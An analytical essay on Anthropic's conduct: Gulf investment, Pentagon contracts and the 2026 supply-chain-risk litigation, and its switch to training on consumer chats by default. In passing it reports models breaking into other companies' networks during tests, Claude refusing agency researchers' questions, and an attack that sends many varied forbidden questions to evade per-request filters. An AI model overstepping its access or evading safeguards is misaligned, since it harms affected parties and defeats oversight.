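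Anthropic's share structure limits that influence further. *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes two kinds of share with a financial value: Class A shares, which carry one vote each, and Class N shares, which have no vote in most matters and belong mainly to strategic business partners. As financial investors, the Gulf funds presumably hold Class A. But the founders control 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses a majority of the board. Even a fund with nearly 5% of the shares would have only about 3% of the general votes and no say in choosing those directors. By this measure, Amodei kept his promise to deny Gulf investors formal control.

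It is more doubtful that Anthropic needed the money. The three rounds brought in $108 billion, and at the end of September 2026 the company held more than that in cash and short-term investments, so it could probably have done without the Gulf's share. Amodei could not have known this in July 2025, when Anthropic was much smaller and expected far less revenue than it later earned. The Gulf funds may also have helped it get a better price from other investors. Still, nobody has shown that Anthropic would have fallen behind without them.

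### The warning about soft power

In the memo, Amodei worried more about the next funding round than about investors' votes. An investor who might put in more money later has what he called "some soft power", because a company hoping for that money has a reason to keep the investor happy. He thought this would make it "a bit harder to resist these things in the future", meaning the deeper involvement he wanted to avoid. He also feared that Anthropic might be unable to raise the largest possible sums without accepting some of that involvement.

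Anthropic went back to both Gulf funds for more money, taking three investments from QIA in nine months and two from MGX in about three months. There is no public evidence that either fund asked for anything in return, or that Anthropic has agreed to build data centres in the Gulf. But soft power would be hard to detect from outside, since it works mostly through what a company decides not to say or do.

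The May 2026 policy paper is a possible example. In it, Anthropic warned about "authoritarian governments" in general, but its examples of censorship, hacking and repression came from China. Amodei's memo had objected to large data centres in the Gulf, and by May 2026 two Gulf governments had a financial interest in Anthropic. The simplest explanation for the focus on China is that it is the main US competitor in AI, and Anthropic would probably have concentrated on it anyway. The Gulf states had also become American partners. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, wrote that US deals with the UAE and Saudi Arabia had opened the way to huge investment in AI infrastructure. Campaigning against chip exports to the Gulf would have meant opposing settled US policy as well as annoying investors.

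The share offering has weakened the pressure that Amodei described. Anthropic can now sell more shares on the open market without asking any one fund to join a private round. Alphabet and six other technology companies bought the shares in the private sale that accompanied the offering. But Anthropic has very large computing bills in the next few years, and if its share price fell, sovereign funds would again be among the few investors able to supply tens of billions of dollars.

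### Whether money and chips are different

Anthropic declined to comment to The Intercept, so Amodei's memo is still the best statement of its defence. He argued that export controls and investment rules deal with different dangers, because export controls concern who has the computing power to build and run advanced AI, while investment concerns who profits from it.

If Abu Dhabi owned 2% of Anthropic and also had a data centre with 50,000 advanced chips, it could use the data centre to train a model to read its citizens' messages, and Anthropic could not stop it. As a shareholder, it would receive part of the value Anthropic creates, but it would not get Claude's weights and could not order the company to build surveillance tools. Its investment would also pay for computers that Anthropic controls. If the aim is to keep democracies ahead, an American company taking Gulf money may even help.

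Refusing MGX's money would not have kept Abu Dhabi out of the industry either. Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) reports that the fund also owns stakes in OpenAI and xAI. MGX could have put the same money into a competitor.

But the distinction does not address another of Amodei's stated concerns, preventing abuses inside authoritarian countries. A profitable investment gives those countries' governments more money to spend as they like. MGX first bought shares when investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, and the company was worth $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day on the Nasdaq. Even allowing for the new shares issued since, that first purchase has probably more than tripled in value on paper. The stake may be small, but Amodei's "real downside" has turned out larger than he could have expected.

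G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, and Mubadala, one of the emirate's sovereign wealth funds, set up MGX in 2024. Its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser, who also chairs G42. The Intercept describes a long series of reports that link him to the surveillance and hacking of dissidents. In 2020 Bill Marczak, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, tied him and G42 to ToTok, a messaging app that the New York Times had exposed as a tool of Emirati spying. A former G42 engineer later told WIRED that AI analysed all the app's calls and chats for anything the government considered suspicious. Amodei fears something very close to this, a state that can watch everyone without needing many people who are willing to help.

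Investing in AI and having access to it are also harder to separate than they seem. The Intercept examined internet address records and found that G42 and MGX had both set up their systems so that staff could use Anthropic's tools, including Claude. The records don't show whether anyone uses them or for what, and an investment firm could have many harmless uses for a chatbot. But they suggest that Anthropic treats customers linked to the Emirati state differently from customers based in China. If the concern is what an authoritarian government might do with powerful AI, Anthropic needs to explain why a company chaired by the UAE's security chief is a safer customer than an ordinary Chinese business.

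Anthropic could give good reasons for worrying more about China than about the UAE. China has its own advanced AI developers and a military that might one day fight the United States, while the UAE depends on American technology and has good relations with Washington. SemiAnalysis argued that the chip deals could deepen that dependence, provided the United States enforced strict security. If Anthropic sells Claude to an Emirati company, it can still refuse harmful requests or cut off the customer, which it could not do with chips that someone else owns. These reasons are strategic, however, and would apply just as well if the UAE treated its dissidents worse than China does.

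Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, broadly supports restricting chip exports to China. But he told The Intercept that the Abu Dhabi stake suggests Anthropic's anti-authoritarian arguments reflect "a cynical policy position" more than "a sincere passion for democracy". He thinks American AI companies talk about national security mainly because it discourages regulation.

The motive of avoiding regulation fits Anthropic less well than some of its competitors. In June 2025 Amodei publicly opposed a proposal to stop US states from regulating AI for ten years, and he has since called for federal laws that would slow his company down. A company that wanted only to avoid regulation would be unlikely to take these positions, even if critics are right that Anthropic worked to weaken particular state bills.

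Tokson's criticism is stronger on democracy itself. Anthropic broke no publicly known promise when it took Gulf money. Its conduct fits the principle that strategic rivals of the United States must not lead in AI, which is narrower than the principle in Amodei's essays. Many people would support the narrower principle, and the US government acts on something like it. But in 2024 Amodei also wrote about people living under authoritarian rule, and Freedom House, which rates political rights and civil liberties around the world, gives the UAE 18 points out of 100.

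## Military and intelligence contracts

Anthropic's wish to keep democracies ahead in AI also led it to sell Claude to American intelligence agencies and the armed forces. It began this work in 2024 and sought more until February 2026, when it refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The government then declared the company a security risk. Amodei counts the dispute among the costly choices that show Anthropic means what it says, while critics point to the military uses it had already accepted.

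### From exceptions to a Pentagon contract

By June 2024 Anthropic had made exceptions to its usage policy, the rules customers must follow, for a few selected government agencies. *Claude goes to War?* (2024), a forum post, quotes Anthropic's announcement of the exceptions, which allowed the agencies to use Claude for legally authorised analysis of foreign intelligence. Anthropic gave mild examples, such as fighting human trafficking or warning of military activity early enough to open "a window for diplomacy". The agencies still had to obey the rest of the policy, including its bans on disinformation campaigns, censorship and the design or use of weapons.

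Those bans apply to ordinary customers too. An archived version of Anthropic's policy also forbids them from campaigning for a politician, lobbying officials or inventing personas to mislead people about who wrote something.

In November 2024 Anthropic and Palantir, a company that sells data-analysis software to governments, announced a partnership with Amazon. The partnership gave US defence and intelligence agencies access to Claude inside Palantir's platform, on systems accredited for classified work. Officials could use Claude to search large amounts of data, find patterns, review documents and make better-informed decisions in "time-sensitive situations". Anthropic's head of sales said the company was proud to be at the forefront of this work.

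The following June the company introduced Claude Gov, a set of models for agencies that handle classified information. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) suggests using them for strategic planning, operational support, intelligence analysis and threat assessment. It also advertises that they "refuse less when engaging with classified information". This has an innocent explanation, since analysts cleared to read classified documents need a model that will process them. But "operational support" goes well beyond the examples from 2024.

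On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO (2025), announced awards to leading American AI companies. Anthropic described its award as a two-year agreement to build prototypes, with a ceiling of $200 million. According to the award record copied by the contracts database HigherGov, the Pentagon committed $1,999,998 at signing, or 1% of the ceiling. How much it paid later is not public. Even the full $200 million, spread over two years, would have equaled about 2% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue each year, so the contract can't have mattered much to the company's finances. It may have mattered more as a way into other government work.

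The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of paperwork, many heavily redacted, that the outlet obtained by suing the government. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each agreed to build tools to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". They also agreed to brief officials on their models, comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy, join simulated crises and forecast the dangers of their own technology. In return, they could receive briefings on military missions and threats.

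### What the written limits allow

Anthropic disclosed its work for the military by announcing each of these steps itself. It is less clear what the military could do with Claude.

Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (16 March 2026) still gives foreign intelligence analysis as the example of what a selected agency may do. It says all other restrictions remain, and its list of them now includes domestic surveillance, which the 2024 list did not mention. Before granting an exception, Anthropic considers whether the model suits the task, along with the agency's legal powers, safeguards, willingness to keep talking to Anthropic, and level of independent and democratic oversight.

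The policy is restrictive if read strictly. It covers only models at ASL-2, which excludes Anthropic's strongest models since Claude Opus 4, and it keeps the ban on using weapons, which seems to rule out helping to choose missile targets. But the same page says Anthropic may "tailor use restrictions" in a government contract whenever it judges the safeguards adequate. The contract therefore matters more than the published policy, and the public has seen only redacted parts of it.

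In an interview that Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reproduces, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, complained that Anthropic's terms forbid "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. Most accounts of the dispute mention only two forbidden uses. One explanation is that Michael was describing Anthropic's standard terms, and that the company was willing to drop most of those restrictions for the Pentagon but not the two in those accounts. If so, the contract under negotiation was much more permissive than the usage policy suggests.

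### The February ultimatum

The administration was already unhappy with Anthropic's limits. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump’s America* cites a Semafor report that law enforcement agencies felt stifled by the company's ban on surveillance work. The open break came when the Pentagon and Anthropic negotiated a follow-up to the July agreement. Claude was already in classified use through Palantir, but the new deal would have allowed the military to deploy it on classified networks under terms set directly with Anthropic.

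The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic wanted the contract to rule out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person deciding. A ban could matter even if the Pentagon always obeyed the law. Suppose an agency may legally buy phone location records from a data broker. A few analysts could use them to follow a few suspects, but Claude could combine them with other records to build a profile of everyone in a city. If no law forbids that, a contract allowing "all lawful purposes" would permit it.

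Anthropic also argued that the contract needed specific language limiting the technology to what it could "reliably and responsibly do", according to The New York Times' *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). This is partly an argument about current models, so a company that objects to autonomous weapons because the software makes mistakes could drop the objection once the software improves.

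The Pentagon replied that private companies should not try to control how the military operates. This is a serious argument, because voters can remove a president but not a chief executive, and few people would want a software supplier to be able to veto a lawful operation. But it is a better argument for switching suppliers than for punishing one that refuses.

By 19 February the Pentagon was threatening to cancel the contract and label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). The government normally reserves that label for companies with ties to foreign adversaries. On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5:01 p.m. that Friday to accept. The same day, Anthropic published its rewritten scaling policy, which dropped its pause commitment, though it held to these two limits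 under threat that week.

Anthropic did not accept. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), on 27 February and 3 March President Trump and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk and ordered all federal agencies to permanently stop using its products. They also banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

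OpenAI reportedly finalised its own deal for classified networks on 27 February. Sam Altman called it "definitely rushed". But OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts forbid using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons or for high-stakes automated decisions, as Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports. As written, those bans cover everything Anthropic had asked for.

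If the clauses are as strong as OpenAI says, the Pentagon did not object to the limits themselves. It may have objected to how Anthropic worded them, to the company judging for itself when a use violated them, or to its public criticism. But the clauses may be weaker than they sound. In the version The Intercept obtained, the government redacted the entire section on "System Oversight". Two other documents indicate that the Pentagon asked OpenAI to minimise its model's refusals, though both parties said these were drafts and that the final contract contained no such provision.

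### Two laws and two courts

The government used two laws against Anthropic, and the company had to challenge them in separate courts. As of late November 2026, it had won one case and was losing the other.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
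| First ruling | 26 March: designation blocked for the time being | 8 April: designation left in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation upheld, 2–1 |
| Position in late November | Permanently blocked | In force while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

Judge Rita Lin decided the San Francisco case. She granted the March injunction and wrote in August that the government's record justifying its actions was "slim". She found that the government had acted to make a public example of Anthropic, and that this violated the First Amendment.

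The appeals court in Washington treated the matter as a question of military judgement from the start. In April it refused to suspend the second designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interference with the Pentagon's choice of AI suppliers during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing.

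Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) covered the September ruling as a victory for Trump and the Pentagon. According to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority gave particular weight to two incidents. Researchers at one agency had put questions to Claude that it refused to answer, and Anthropic had objected that a potential Pentagon operation would breach its terms of use. The majority found that the Pentagon reasonably feared soldiers could die if the model refused to cooperate during a mission. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law also required malicious intent, which nobody had shown.

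*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, adds that Anthropic later resolved the refusals. The government also dropped its claim that the company could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. On this reasoning, almost any company that trains a model to refuse some requests could qualify as a risk.

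The two courts disagreed most sharply about motive. Lin saw the designation as retaliation for Anthropic's public statements. The appeals court held that it was unrelated to the company's advocacy and resulted only from its refusal to accept a contract term, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The court also accepted that the Pentagon had skipped procedures required before acting, but considered the error harmless.

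The order of events fits Lin's view better. Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court that it received the formal determination, dated 3 March, only on 19 March. Hegseth had publicly announced the designation four days before he signed the determination. Seventeen former national security officials who served presidents of both parties, including Avril Haines and Susan Rice, made this point in a brief supporting a rehearing. They wrote that "conclusion first and justification later is the hallmark of pretext," according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The dates are not in dispute, though the brief supports one side in the case.

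On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has overturned rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

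In May the Pentagon signed agreements with seven other companies for its classified networks, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, DW reported. By September it expected to have all classified AI work off Claude by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). When CNBC asked Michael on 20 November whether the Pentagon still used Claude, he answered, "Not for sort of war activities", which does not rule out other uses. In May he had called Anthropic's Mythos, a model that is unusually good at finding security flaws in software, "a separate national security moment" that the whole government was handling. Contractors must remove Anthropic's products from Pentagon work only if a contracting officer tells them to in writing, and Lin's injunction still blocks the much wider ban.

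### Claude in military operations

The firmest evidence of military use is an April order from the D.C. Circuit, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The court wrote that the Pentagon began using Claude in 2024 "in connection with various military operations" but did not specify which operations.

According to The Intercept, the Wall Street Journal reported in March that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Anthropic's models in bombing Iran, including for "target identification", despite Hegseth's ban. The Financial Times also reported in *Anthropic reopens Pentagon talks as tech groups push Trump* that Claude supported air strikes on Iran. Two newspapers have reported Claude's use in the war, so it is fairly well established, but its exact role is unclear.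 "Target identification" could mean summarising reports about a building that officers already suspected or proposing the building in the first place.

The evidence about Venezuela is weaker. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* relays an Al Jazeera report that the US military apparently used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro.

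The most serious suggestion is that Claude played some part in an American air strike that, according to The Intercept, killed 120 schoolchildren on the first day of the Iran war. The Intercept reports that when Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in the strike, he said he did not know. It offers no evidence that Claude helped choose the target, so the link remains an allegation unless an official inquiry or first-hand reporting supports it.

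Amodei's answer is alarming but plausible. If a business uses Claude on Anthropic's own service, Anthropic can look for signs of misuse and close the account. If an intelligence officer uses it on a classified network to rank possible missile sites, the questions and answers are military secrets that stay on that network. Most Anthropic employees would have no right to see them, and a contractor such as Palantir may run the system instead of Anthropic. Anthropic can write limits into the contract and train the model to refuse some requests, but after that the company learns mostly what the customer chooses to tell it.

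The appeals court's evidence shows that Anthropic is sometimes told about potential operations, since it objected to one, presumably after someone at the Pentagon asked the company about it. The objection is also unusually good evidence that Anthropic took its terms seriously, because the company appears to have objected in private. The public doesn't know what the operation was or whether Anthropic held to its position.

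Classified use is hard to see, which also weakens the two limits. Anthropic could sign a contract that forbids mass surveillance and never find out that an agency had broken it. It would be hard to stop an agency determined to ignore the ban, but officials inside the agency could cite it when objecting, and Anthropic would have grounds to end the contract if a breach leaked.

### The arguments over taking part

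In its July 2025 announcement, Anthropic justified working with the military by saying that democracies need to maintain "technological leadership to protect against authoritarian misuse". Better intelligence can also prevent violence, if it warns of an attack in time or distinguishes a weapons depot from a clinic. And a supplier that cares about reliability can tell officers where a model is likely to fail, which a supplier interested only in sales may not do.

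A more familiar argument is that the military will use AI anyway, so a careful company may as well provide it. The events of 2026 support the first half, because the Pentagon had signed seven other suppliers about two months after it formally excluded Anthropic. But they also suggest that the military did not need Anthropic. The company's influence seems to have depended on the Pentagon's goodwill, since it could not get two clauses into a contract after spending nearly two years building the relationship.

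The former officials also argue that excluding Anthropic hurts the country by cutting the Pentagon off from advanced tools, and they cite the Pentagon's continued interest in Mythos. That interest is hard to reconcile with the claim that the company's products endanger national security. The government could reply that the more the military relies on Claude, the more harm a refusal in the middle of an operation would do.

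Critics of Anthropic's military work mostly object to the parts it never refused to do. Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military uses of AI at the University of Cambridge, told The Intercept that the companies' engineers work "in lockstep" with the Pentagon on systems for "surveillance, targeting, and killing". She pointed out that the companies announced their firm red lines long after signing contracts that mention "autonomous systems".

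Her point about the dates is correct, but the contracts do not contradict the red lines. The phrase comes from language shared by all four companies, which lists autonomous systems, intelligence analysis and cybersecurity as areas where the models might be improved. An autonomous system can be unarmed, such as a supply vehicle. The contracts show that Anthropic agreed to work close to its red lines, but the redactions make it impossible to tell how close.

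Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objected to the clause that has the companies forecast the risks of their own products. She called it a conflict of interest and said independent assessors should do this work, especially after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' networks during tests. The objection has particular force for Anthropic, whose reputation for worrying about AI was helping it win military business. In July 2025 it offered its "advanced risk forecasting capabilities" as one of its strengths.

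Helen Toner of Georgetown University, a former OpenAI board member, said in the Altoona Mirror's *Pentagon to use AI on classified systems after tech deals* (2026) that much of modern war consists of people in command centres making complicated decisions about fast-moving events. She said AI can help by summarising information or watching surveillance feeds. The article presents her remarks alongside worries that commanders will rely too heavily on such tools.

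This concern involves the largest gap in Anthropic's limits. If Claude lists 200 possible targets overnight and an officer has ten minutes to approve them, the officer has three seconds for each one. A ban on fully autonomous weapons doesn't prevent this, because a person still makes every decision. A ban on domestic surveillance also doesn't protect anyone outside the United States, where Anthropic's exceptions expressly allow intelligence analysis.

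### A narrow refusal with a high price

Anthropic says its refusal has lost it billions of dollars in business and damaged its reputation, according to Adevărul. Anthropic is suing the government, so it has reason to estimate its losses generously, and no court has confirmed the figure. But it was obvious in advance that refusing would put far more business at risk than the contract itself, which had a $200 million ceiling. Hegseth told Amodei three days before the deadline what would happen, and many large companies that might buy Claude also sell to the Pentagon.

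Anthropic may also have benefited from the dispute. It got months of publicity as the AI developer that had stood up to the Pentagon, which probably helped it attract some recruits and customers. Even so, the simplest explanation for its stance is that Amodei cared about the two limits and accepted a serious risk to keep them. Provoking a designation meant for foreign adversaries, a few months before an enormous share offering, would be a strange way to market the company.

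How much this reflects on Anthropic's safety brand depends on what one thinks the brand promised. Anthropic never said it would stay out of war, but it did publish a ban on weapons use and said in March 2026 that the ban still applied to government customers. At the time, it was selling a model that the military had reportedly used to identify targets. If the Pentagon's contract permitted that use, Anthropic's public page was misleading about the rules. If it did not, the military broke the terms, and Anthropic either did not know or did not say so. Anthropic did not comment when The Intercept asked about its contracts.

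The dispute was also a setback for the race to the top. OpenAI adopted limits that sound like Anthropic's, which Amodei could fairly claim as a success if they prove as strong. But any company negotiating with the Pentagon has seen what can happen to a supplier that insists on its limits. The former officials warned the court that no developer can keep its safety promises "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation". A rival deciding whether to copy Anthropic's limits would have to weigh the recruits it might attract against the risk of losing every customer that works for the Pentagon.

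## Training on consumer conversations by default

Anthropic's stand against mass surveillance was about the government's potential use of people's data, but the company had also made promises about its own use. Until 2025, it told Claude users that, with a few exceptions, it would train its models on their conversations only with their permission. It then changed its terms and asked for that permission on a screen with the answer already set to yes.

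### The earlier promise

Anthropic wrote in an earlier version of its *Privacy Policy* that it would "not use your Inputs or Outputs to train our models" except in three cases. If its safety systems flagged a conversation, the company could use it to get better at detecting misuse. It could also use conversations that people reported, for example by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and those of users who had "explicitly opted in". Axios' *What Anthropic's AI knows about you* (2024) described this as an "opt-in" approach and noted that a dialog box explained the rule to people when they gave feedback.

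Anthropic went further when it launched Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. Under the heading "Commitment to safety and privacy", its announcement called privacy one of its "core constitutional principles" and said, "We do not train our generative models on user-submitted data" without explicit permission. (Generative models produce text, while classifiers sort it, for instance into harmful and harmless.) It added, "To date we have not used any customer or user-submitted data" to train generative models. *Anthropic Introduces Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2024), a post on the technology blog Daring Fireball, quotes the passage and adds, "Even Apple can't say that." Willison (2024) quoted it the same day, so the promise was winning Anthropic some goodwill. A later copy of the announcement lacks the "To date" sentence and carries a notice about updated consumer terms, so Anthropic probably removed the sentence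 once it was no longer true.

The promise was also somewhat broader than Anthropic's privacy policy, which allowed the company to remove the user's ID from flagged conversations and train "internal generative models" on them without asking the user. The "To date" sentence implies that Anthropic had not done so by June 2024, but the announcement did not disclose that the policy allowed it.

Anthropic had meanwhile shortened the time it kept conversations. It once deleted consumer chats within 90 days, according to *Data input controls and audit*, an undated part of its reply to the British government about AI safety policy. It cut the default to 30 days around the time it launched its iPhone app, according to its *Updates to our Acceptable Use Policy*.

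### What changed in August 2025

On 28 August 2025, Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* announced new terms for the Free, Pro and Max plans, including use of the coding agent Claude Code from those accounts. The terms did not apply to Claude for Work, Claude for Government or Claude for Education, or to businesses and developers who connect their own software to Claude, directly or through Amazon or Google.

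| | Before | After, if the user allows training | After, if the user refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can Anthropic train on ordinary chats? | No | Yes | No |
| How long does it keep them? | 30 days | Up to five years | 30 days |
| Can it train on flagged or reported chats? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Anthropic said that keeping data for five years instead of 30 days would support model development and safety work. According to heise's *Opt-out required*, the company also expected consistent data over longer periods to make models behave more predictably. Anthropic promised to filter or obscure sensitive data and not to sell any of it.

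Existing users originally had until 28 September to choose. Goldfarb's *Updates to Anthropic’s Claude AI Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), a law firm's note of 17 September, still gives that date, but Anthropic's announcement now gives 8 October, so the company seems to have extended the deadline late. The announcement is still dated August and doesn't mention the earlier deadline. After 8 October, users had to make a choice to keep using Claude.

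The new terms applied only to new or resumed chats. On a help page archived that October, Anthropic said it may use "the entire related conversation". Someone who reopened a long conversation from the previous year about a divorce to ask one more question would apparently have made all of it available for training. Anthropic excluded "incognito" chats, and files in connected services such as Google Drive unless the user copied their contents into the chat.

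### A switch already set to "On"

Existing users saw the choice in a pop-up window, which The Verge described in *Anthropic will start training its AI models on chat transcripts*. The window had "Updates to Consumer Terms and Policies" in large letters at the top and an "Accept" button further down. Below the button was a line in smaller print beginning "Allow the use of your chats and coding sessions", with a switch that Anthropic had set to "On". Users could postpone the decision by clicking "Not now". The Verge warned that many might quickly click "Accept" without reading what they were agreeing to.

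In the window, a single click accepted the new terms and also allowed Anthropic to train on the user's chats, because the training switch was on by default. To accept the terms but refuse training, a user had to notice the smaller print and move the switch before clicking. Anthropic said in its announcement that it was "giving users the choice" and included a picture of the window, but the text didn't mention the default.

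Psychologists have long known that such details matter. In an experiment published in 2003, Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online to imagine that they had just moved to a new state and had to decide whether to be organ donors. Of those told that residents were not donors by default, 42% chose to become donors, while 82% of those told that residents were donors by default remained donors. Both groups could change the answer with one click. A third group had to choose with no answer preselected, and 79% of them agreed to donate.

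The third group's result suggests that most people in the experiment were willing to donate when simply asked, so the opt-out default produced roughly the outcome they wanted and the opt-in default suppressed it. Claude's users might likewise be happy, on the whole, to help improve a product they like. But they might feel differently about giving a company their private conversations, and their responses to a screen with the answer already filled in can't show which is true.

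Anthropic was making every user answer, so it could easily have found out who wanted to allow training by replacing the switch with two equal buttons, "Allow" and "Don't allow". It would have lost only the permission of people who did not want to give it or had not noticed that they were giving it. Companies often defend defaults by saying that most people never open their settings, so something has to happen to those who don't choose, but that defense does not apply when every user has to answer.

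Neither Anthropic's announcement nor its help pages give the share of users who switched training off, so the size of the effect on Claude's users is uncertain. Users can switch it off at any time. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, doing so keeps both old and new chats out of future training but doesn't remove them from models that Anthropic has already trained or is training at the time. A user who clicked "Accept" in September 2025 and noticed the switch the following March could not remove six months of conversations from any model trained by then.

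### How Anthropic compared with its rivals

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford study, compared the privacy disclosures of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which by some estimates together had nearly 90% of the US chatbot market. The researchers collected 28 documents, including privacy policies, the pages linked from them and the notices inside each chatbot. They classified each company's disclosures by hand, using categories based mainly on California's privacy law, and a second team member reviewed each classification. Most of the documents dated from May 2025, before Anthropic changed its terms, but the researchers took account of the change before publishing.

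They found that all six companies now appear to train on consumers' chats by default. Anthropic had previously been the exception because it required users to opt in. As with Gulf investment, Anthropic's rivals did not adopt its stricter practice, and Anthropic eventually joined them. The race to the top seems to have failed here even though the practice was easy to copy and had earned Anthropic public praise.

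Anthropic still did better than several rivals on other points. It offered a clear way to opt out, which the researchers could not find at Meta. It limited how long it kept ordinary chats, while Amazon, Meta and OpenAI kept some or all of theirs indefinitely. Four of the six companies appeared to train on children's chats, but Anthropic did not accept users under 18, though it did not check ages.

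The researchers based these comparisons on what companies disclosed, not on what they did, and sometimes had to infer practices that the policies didn't mention. Amazon's written policies, for example, did not mention AI training, so the researchers relied on a notice inside its chatbot. The study is also inconsistent in places. Its summary table lists Google as offering a clear way to opt out, but according to the text, Google offered none. The finding about Anthropic is firmer because the company's own terms confirm it.

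King and colleagues also criticise OpenAI for labelling its training switch "Improve the model for everyone", which they think plays on users' guilt. Anthropic made a similar appeal in its announcement, telling users "you'll help us improve model safety". Users have more reason to believe Anthropic than OpenAI about safety, but that also makes Anthropic's appeal more effective at pressuring them.

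US regulators had done little about this when the study appeared. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, had forced three companies to delete personal data they had used to train AI, along with the resulting algorithms. But it had taken no privacy action against a large developer of language models. Under President Biden, the agency had cautioned AI companies against changing their policies in ways that obscure important details, according to AI News. Anthropic could answer that it published its change and showed it to every user, but the small print and the preselected answer are harder to defend.

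European law requires a company to have a legal basis for using personal data, such as the person's consent or a "legitimate interest" of the company that the person's rights do not outweigh. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, reports that Anthropic cited its legitimate interest in ensuring that "artificial intelligence has a positive impact on society". Wheeler notes that this fits Anthropic's image as a safety and research company. Anthropic therefore did not rely only on users' consent as its legal basis, even though it presented the change as a choice.

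### Whether the data was for safety

*Anthropic users face a new choice* (Loizos, 2025) reports that when TechCrunch asked what had prompted the change, Anthropic pointed to its blog post. In the post, Anthropic said the data would make its systems for detecting harmful content more accurate and less likely to flag harmless conversations, and would improve future models at "skills like coding, analysis, and reasoning".

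The safety reason is real but cannot explain most of the change. Anthropic could already train its safety classifiers on flagged conversations under the old policy, and it still uses flagged conversations from people who opt out. The switch mainly adds conversations that its filters did not flag. Some of these would help with safety, such as one in which a fraudster asks Claude for a dozen ordinary-looking letters from a bank and no single letter triggers the filter. If Anthropic later learns about the fraud, it could use the stored conversation to train a classifier to recognise the next one. But the great majority of unflagged conversations are presumably harmless, and they are more useful for making Claude better at what people ask it to do.

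Anthropic could also have offered separate switches for safety systems and general training. Because it offered only one, people who wanted to help catch scammers also had to help build a more capable product, and the company can't say how many of them would have agreed to general training on its own.

### Data kept for business customers

Anthropic later adopted a data rule with a much clearer safety purpose. Some business customers had contracts under which Anthropic kept neither their prompts nor Claude's answers. From 9 June 2026, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) required the company to keep both for 30 days when these customers used Mythos 5, Fable 5 or later models of similar capability. The rule changed nothing for consumers, whose chats Anthropic already kept for at least 30 days.

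Anthropic explained that some attacks are visible only across many requests. An attacker might send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden question, hoping that one gets through. A filter that checks each request separately and doesn't store it can miss the pattern. The company promised not to train on the data, let only a small group of approved reviewers read it, and logged each time they did so in a record they could not alter.

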